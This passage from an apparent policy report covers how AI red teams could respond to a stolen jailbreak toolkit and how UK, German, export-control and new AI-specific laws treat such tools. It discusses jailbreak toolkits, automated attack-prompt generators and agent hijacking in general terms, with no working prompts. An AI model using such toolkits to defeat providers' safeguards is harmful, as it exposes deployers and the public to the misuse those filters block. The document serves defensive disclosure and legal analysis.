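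FireEye was fortunate that the stolen collection contained no zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's vendor doesn't yet know about. It did not expect the theft to improve the attacker's abilities greatly. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) contrasts this theft with that of the US National Security Agency's hacking tools, which North Korea and Russia used in attacks that cost more than $10 billion. The agency builds purpose-made weapons, whereas FireEye based its tools largely on malware it had seen in other people's attacks.

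An AI red team's private library may resemble the agency's collection more than FireEye's, because much of its value comes from jailbreaks that companies haven't fixed. The team can reduce the danger by reporting new jailbreaks promptly, since a thief gains little from a prompt that every major provider already blocks.

### Responding to a leaked jailbreak toolkit

A team whose toolkit is stolen could follow FireEye's approach, but several steps would be harder. It would first use its access logs to work out what the thief took. If the logs are incomplete, it should assume the thief took everything.

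The team would then notify every affected deployer. Its records show which models each attack worked on, but models it never tested may also be vulnerable, so it should quickly run the stolen attacks against other major ones. The team is unlikely to know every business that has built a chatbot on the affected models, but the model makers know their customers and can pass the warning on, particularly to those that use older versions or run their own filters. The team should collect security contacts and agree on encrypted channels before anything goes missing, because messages to a company's public inbox may go unanswered for days.

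A jailbreak red team differs most from FireEye in how it can share countermeasures. FireEye could publish rules for detecting its tools without publishing the tools themselves. A jailbreak prompt that helps a company train its filter is also a working attack, so the team can't post it on GitHub. It can send examples privately to the providers and publish digital fingerprints of the exact prompts, though changing one character of a prompt would defeat its fingerprint. It could also release a trained filter for small deployers, but attackers could download the filter and practise against it.

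If the stolen software writes new prompts, the team can run its own copy and give the providers thousands of the results to train their filters on. This would prepare the filters for much of what the thief is likely to produce, but it would work less well if the thief connected the software to a stronger AI model.

Earlier experiments suggest the repairs could be fairly quick. Peng and colleagues trained a filter from one example of each jailbreak strategy, and Sangfor needed 16 to 24 hours to update its commercial filter for a new threat. But a company that handled twenty stolen techniques one at a time at Sangfor's speed would need about two to three weeks, so the team should send the most dangerous ones first.

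Finally, the team would retest each model with hundreds of new variations on each stolen technique, and repeat the tests after every major update. Existing copies of open-weight models would stay vulnerable.

FireEye announced the theft of its tools and released its defences at the same time. An AI red team would do better to warn the main providers a few days before announcing a theft, unless the thief has already published the material. It should still make a public announcement that names the affected models and the broad classes of attack. The thief would learn nothing new from this, and deployers whom the team couldn't contact would know to ask their suppliers for an update.

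### Cobalt Strike and the campaign against pirated copies

Fortra sells Cobalt Strike to professional red teams, which use it to imitate an intruder inside a customer's network. The tool dates from 2012, and Fortra bought it in 2020. Criminals wanted the same abilities, so they altered old versions to work without a licence. Microsoft says attackers used one of these "cracked" copies in the 2021 ransomware attack that took Ireland's health service, an organisation of more than 100,000 people, offline. Over two years, hackers used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices.

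Vetting customers can stop a criminal from buying a tool like Cobalt Strike under a false company name, but it does little once a legitimate customer's copy leaks, because criminals can then get the tool without going through the seller. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, criminals downloaded pirated versions from illegal marketplaces.

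Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share threat information, therefore went after the copies in use. On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York let them seize domain names and take down the internet addresses of servers hosting cracked versions, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft and Fortra crack down on malicious Cobalt Strike servers* (2023). Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* calls this a change of method. In earlier cases, its Digital Crimes Unit had cut off the servers that controlled a particular family of malware, but this time it was trying to remove illegal copies of a legitimate product.

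The partners automated much of the work, including finding and verifying illegal copies and notifying hosting companies. Police also took part, and in June 2024 an international operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency took hundreds of rogue copies offline, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*.

In March 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the partners had seized more than 200 domains. By then, they usually took down an illegal server within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks worldwide. Most of the domains were under US jurisdiction, because the partners worked through American courts.

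These figures come from Fortra, and they count copies of one product rather than attacks. Fortra's Bob Erdman told ITPro that attackers would move their servers further afield or use less popular tools, and that some had already changed their methods. BI.ZONE's data also suggests that attackers are switching tools. Attacks have probably fallen by less than 80%, if at all.

If a jailbreak toolkit were pirated, its owner would find this campaign hard to copy. Cobalt Strike's operators need a server that infected machines can contact, so investigators can search the internet for it and ask the hosting company to shut it down. A jailbreak toolkit can run on a laptop and send ordinary requests to an AI provider, so there may be no server to find, though the provider can close the attacker's account.

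The campaign also depended on the copies being illegal. An owner could use copyright law against people who copy a private toolkit, but not against people who merely download and share promptfoo or garak, because those tools' licences permit it. Copyright would also do little to stop someone who rebuilds the method from a description.

### Section 3A of the UK Computer Misuse Act

Criminal and export laws can apply whether or not a copy infringes copyright. The table lists the most relevant British, German and international rules. Lawmakers did not write these rules with AI models in mind, except for the offence on image generators, so the last column is an inference from their wording.

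| Rule | What it restricts | Does it reach a jailbreak toolkit? |
|---|---|---|
| UK section 3A | Making or supplying tools for computer misuse | Yes, if the maker intends it for hacking |
| German section 202c | Programs whose purpose is to spy on, intercept or tamper with data | Rarely, and not ordinary testing tools |
| Wassenaar controls | Exporting tools that deliver or control intrusion software | Probably not, with exceptions for some attacks on agents |
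| UK image-generator offence | Tools for creating child sexual abuse images | Possibly, if someone adapts it for that purpose |

Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act in 2006. Under the official text, *Computer misuse offences*, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending that someone will use it for hacking or related offences. It is also a crime to supply one believing that such use is likely, or to obtain one for that purpose. An article can be any program or data in electronic form, so it could be a toolkit or a single saved prompt. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

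Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports that the security industry worried from the start that the law would catch useful tools, and that the government issued guidelines after lobbying. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance tells prosecutors that possession alone is not an offence and that a supplier must believe misuse is likely, not merely suspect it. Prosecutors should consider whether the tool has widespread legitimate use, a substantial number of installations and a purpose other than crime, and whether the supplier sent it to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" or posted it openly.

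On those criteria, promptfoo looks safe because it has hundreds of thousands of users and an obvious legitimate purpose. A researcher who posts new, working cyber jailbreaks on a public forum is in a weaker position, though prosecutors would still have to prove intention or belief. The guidance gives red teams a legal reason, as well as a security one, to share their most dangerous material only with people they have vetted.

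A supplier commits the offence only if the tool is for use in another computer offence. A criminal who sells a jailbreak so that buyers can make an AI model break into company networks easily meets that condition, because the buyers' intrusions would be offences even if jailbreaking the model were legal.

Section 3A is harder to apply to jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons. Making such a weapon is a serious crime, but it isn't computer misuse, so the section would apply only if the jailbreak itself counted as unauthorised access to a program or data.

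There are arguments on both sides about whether jailbreaking a chatbot is unauthorised access. The House of Lords held that an employee with permission to see some client accounts committed an offence by opening others, if the employer had clearly defined the limits. An AI company could argue that its usage policy sets similar limits. The user could reply that the model wrote a new answer and didn't open a forbidden file. The user might also cite a case in which two police officers asked a computer operator for records they wanted for private purposes. The House of Lords later agreed that no unauthorised access had occurred, because the operator was entitled to look up the records. That comparison is shaky, because the officers asked a person, while a chatbot user operates a computer directly.

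### Section 202c of the German Criminal Code

German law punishes anyone who makes, obtains or distributes a program whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data, if they do so in preparation for such an offence. The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison and is now two, according to the wording in the Partei des Fortschritts' *Positionspapier* (2024).

Soon after the law took effect in 2007, the head of a security-testing company and a Berlin professor challenged it. The company used some programs from anonymous hacker forums. The professor put security tools on a website for students, knew that outsiders could download them, and had heard that a few students had misused them.

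In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, declined to hear the complaints but read the offence narrowly. The offence covers a program only if someone developed or modified it intending to commit the crime and that intention is objectively visible. Being suitable for crime isn't enough, so dual-use tools fall outside the law. A tester may even obtain real malware to check a system with the consent of whoever controls it.

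A defensive jailbreak toolkit should therefore be legally safe as long as its documentation and use fit its stated purpose. A criminal who modifies it to steal data could commit the offence, but the original maker would not. Even then, the offence applies only if the planned crime is bypassing a protection to reach data meant for someone else, intercepting private data, altering data or sabotaging computers. A prompt that makes an office assistant reveal another person's files might qualify, but one that makes a chatbot explain an explosive probably wouldn't, because it does none of these things.

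German researchers remain uneasy despite the ruling. In *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper from the German Informatics Society, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) want lawmakers to change or abolish section 202c and punish criminal use of a tool, not its production. They argue that criminals use such tools anyway, so the ban mainly hinders people who want to find flaws and report them. They also note that consent can be hard to get. One independent researcher asked makers for permission to test their products, and only 15% replied. Testing a chatbot could raise the same problem, because the deployer, the model maker and the cloud host may all have a say.

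One paper says that a court convicted the programmer in the Modern Solution case under section 202c, but heise online's *CCC* attributes the conviction to section 202a, which punishes unauthorised access itself. Heise is probably right, because the dispute was over whether a password counted as the special protection that section 202a requires. The case is therefore a better warning about testing without permission than about owning tools.

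A 2024 reform draft left section 202c unchanged because the justice minister thought that, once the draft changed two related sections, ethical hackers would lack the intent that section 202c requires. Parliament never passed the draft, and heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reports that the ministry was still examining the question and had no timetable. Law professor Dennis-Kenji Kipker warns in heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* that researchers may have trouble proving good intentions, especially under section 202c. A red team with staff in Germany would be wise to keep written permissions and a dated record of why it built each tool.

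### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013, it added "intrusion software" to its definitions. The term means software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and to extract or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. Access Now, a digital rights group, says the controls are poorly understood, partly because the definition is separate from the list of controlled items. States control the systems that generate, direct or deliver intrusion software, and some of the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself.

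The American version took eight years. Officials proposed a rule in 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many of them warning that it could cripple security research. The United States then renegotiated the international text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) explains that since 2017 the revised text has exempted technical knowledge exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

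Sharing counts as disclosure here only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix, and the purpose is to resolve it. The bureau's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that a researcher needs no licence to send an unpublished exploit privately to a foreign vendor. A separate licence exception covers delivery software, but it excludes many foreign government agencies, even when they want the software for disclosure.

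Publicly available software is not subject to the American export rules. The bureau applies this to tools for "jailbreaking" a phone (removing the manufacturer's restrictions). A commercial tool specially designed to deliver exploits to the phone may need an export licence, but a freely available one does not. Similarly, a presentation from the Wassenaar Arrangement lists penetration-testing software as controlled unless it is open source.

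AI jailbreaks have little in common with phone jailbreaks. The Wassenaar definition concerns protections that ensure a device runs code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted area. A model's refusal to discuss nerve agents is a different kind of protection, and a prompt that overcomes it usually leaves the computer running as designed. Most AI jailbreak toolkits therefore probably fall outside the controls. A tool that hijacks an AI agent and makes it run hostile code on someone's machine is much closer to what the definition covers.

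If the controls did apply, they would create an awkward incentive to publish. A team could publish its toolkit without a licence, but might need one to send the same files privately to a foreign government's safety institute. British prosecutors would view the private transfer more favourably than publication, so a team that works across borders can't assume that the most cautious choice in one legal system is also the easiest in another.

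Governments can also impose controls beyond those in the Wassenaar text. The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that officials could place an AI product under export controls within a day, so a team shouldn't treat an exemption in the standard list as permanent.

### New rules for AI tools

Some newer laws name AI, but they cover one kind of content, not jailbreaks in general. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. The definition, quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, includes tools made or adapted for "facilitating the creation of" these images. It clearly covers AI models optimised for this purpose, and it might also cover a jailbreak toolkit adapted to make an ordinary image model produce such images. Possession is enough for the offence, unlike under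 section 3A.

This could create a problem for red teams that need to check whether a model blocks such images. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) describes an amendment that lets "authorised testers" from the technology industry and child protection charities do this work, which existing criminal law had prevented. Good intentions may not make the testing lawful, so a team should confirm that it is authorised before it adds requests for such images to a toolkit or stores any results.

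A similar Australian bill from July 2025 would make it an offence to download, access or supply technology for creating child abuse material, or to enable someone else's access, according to OECD's *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025* (2026). An international team that shares a toolkit would need to check the rules in each country where its members can open the files.
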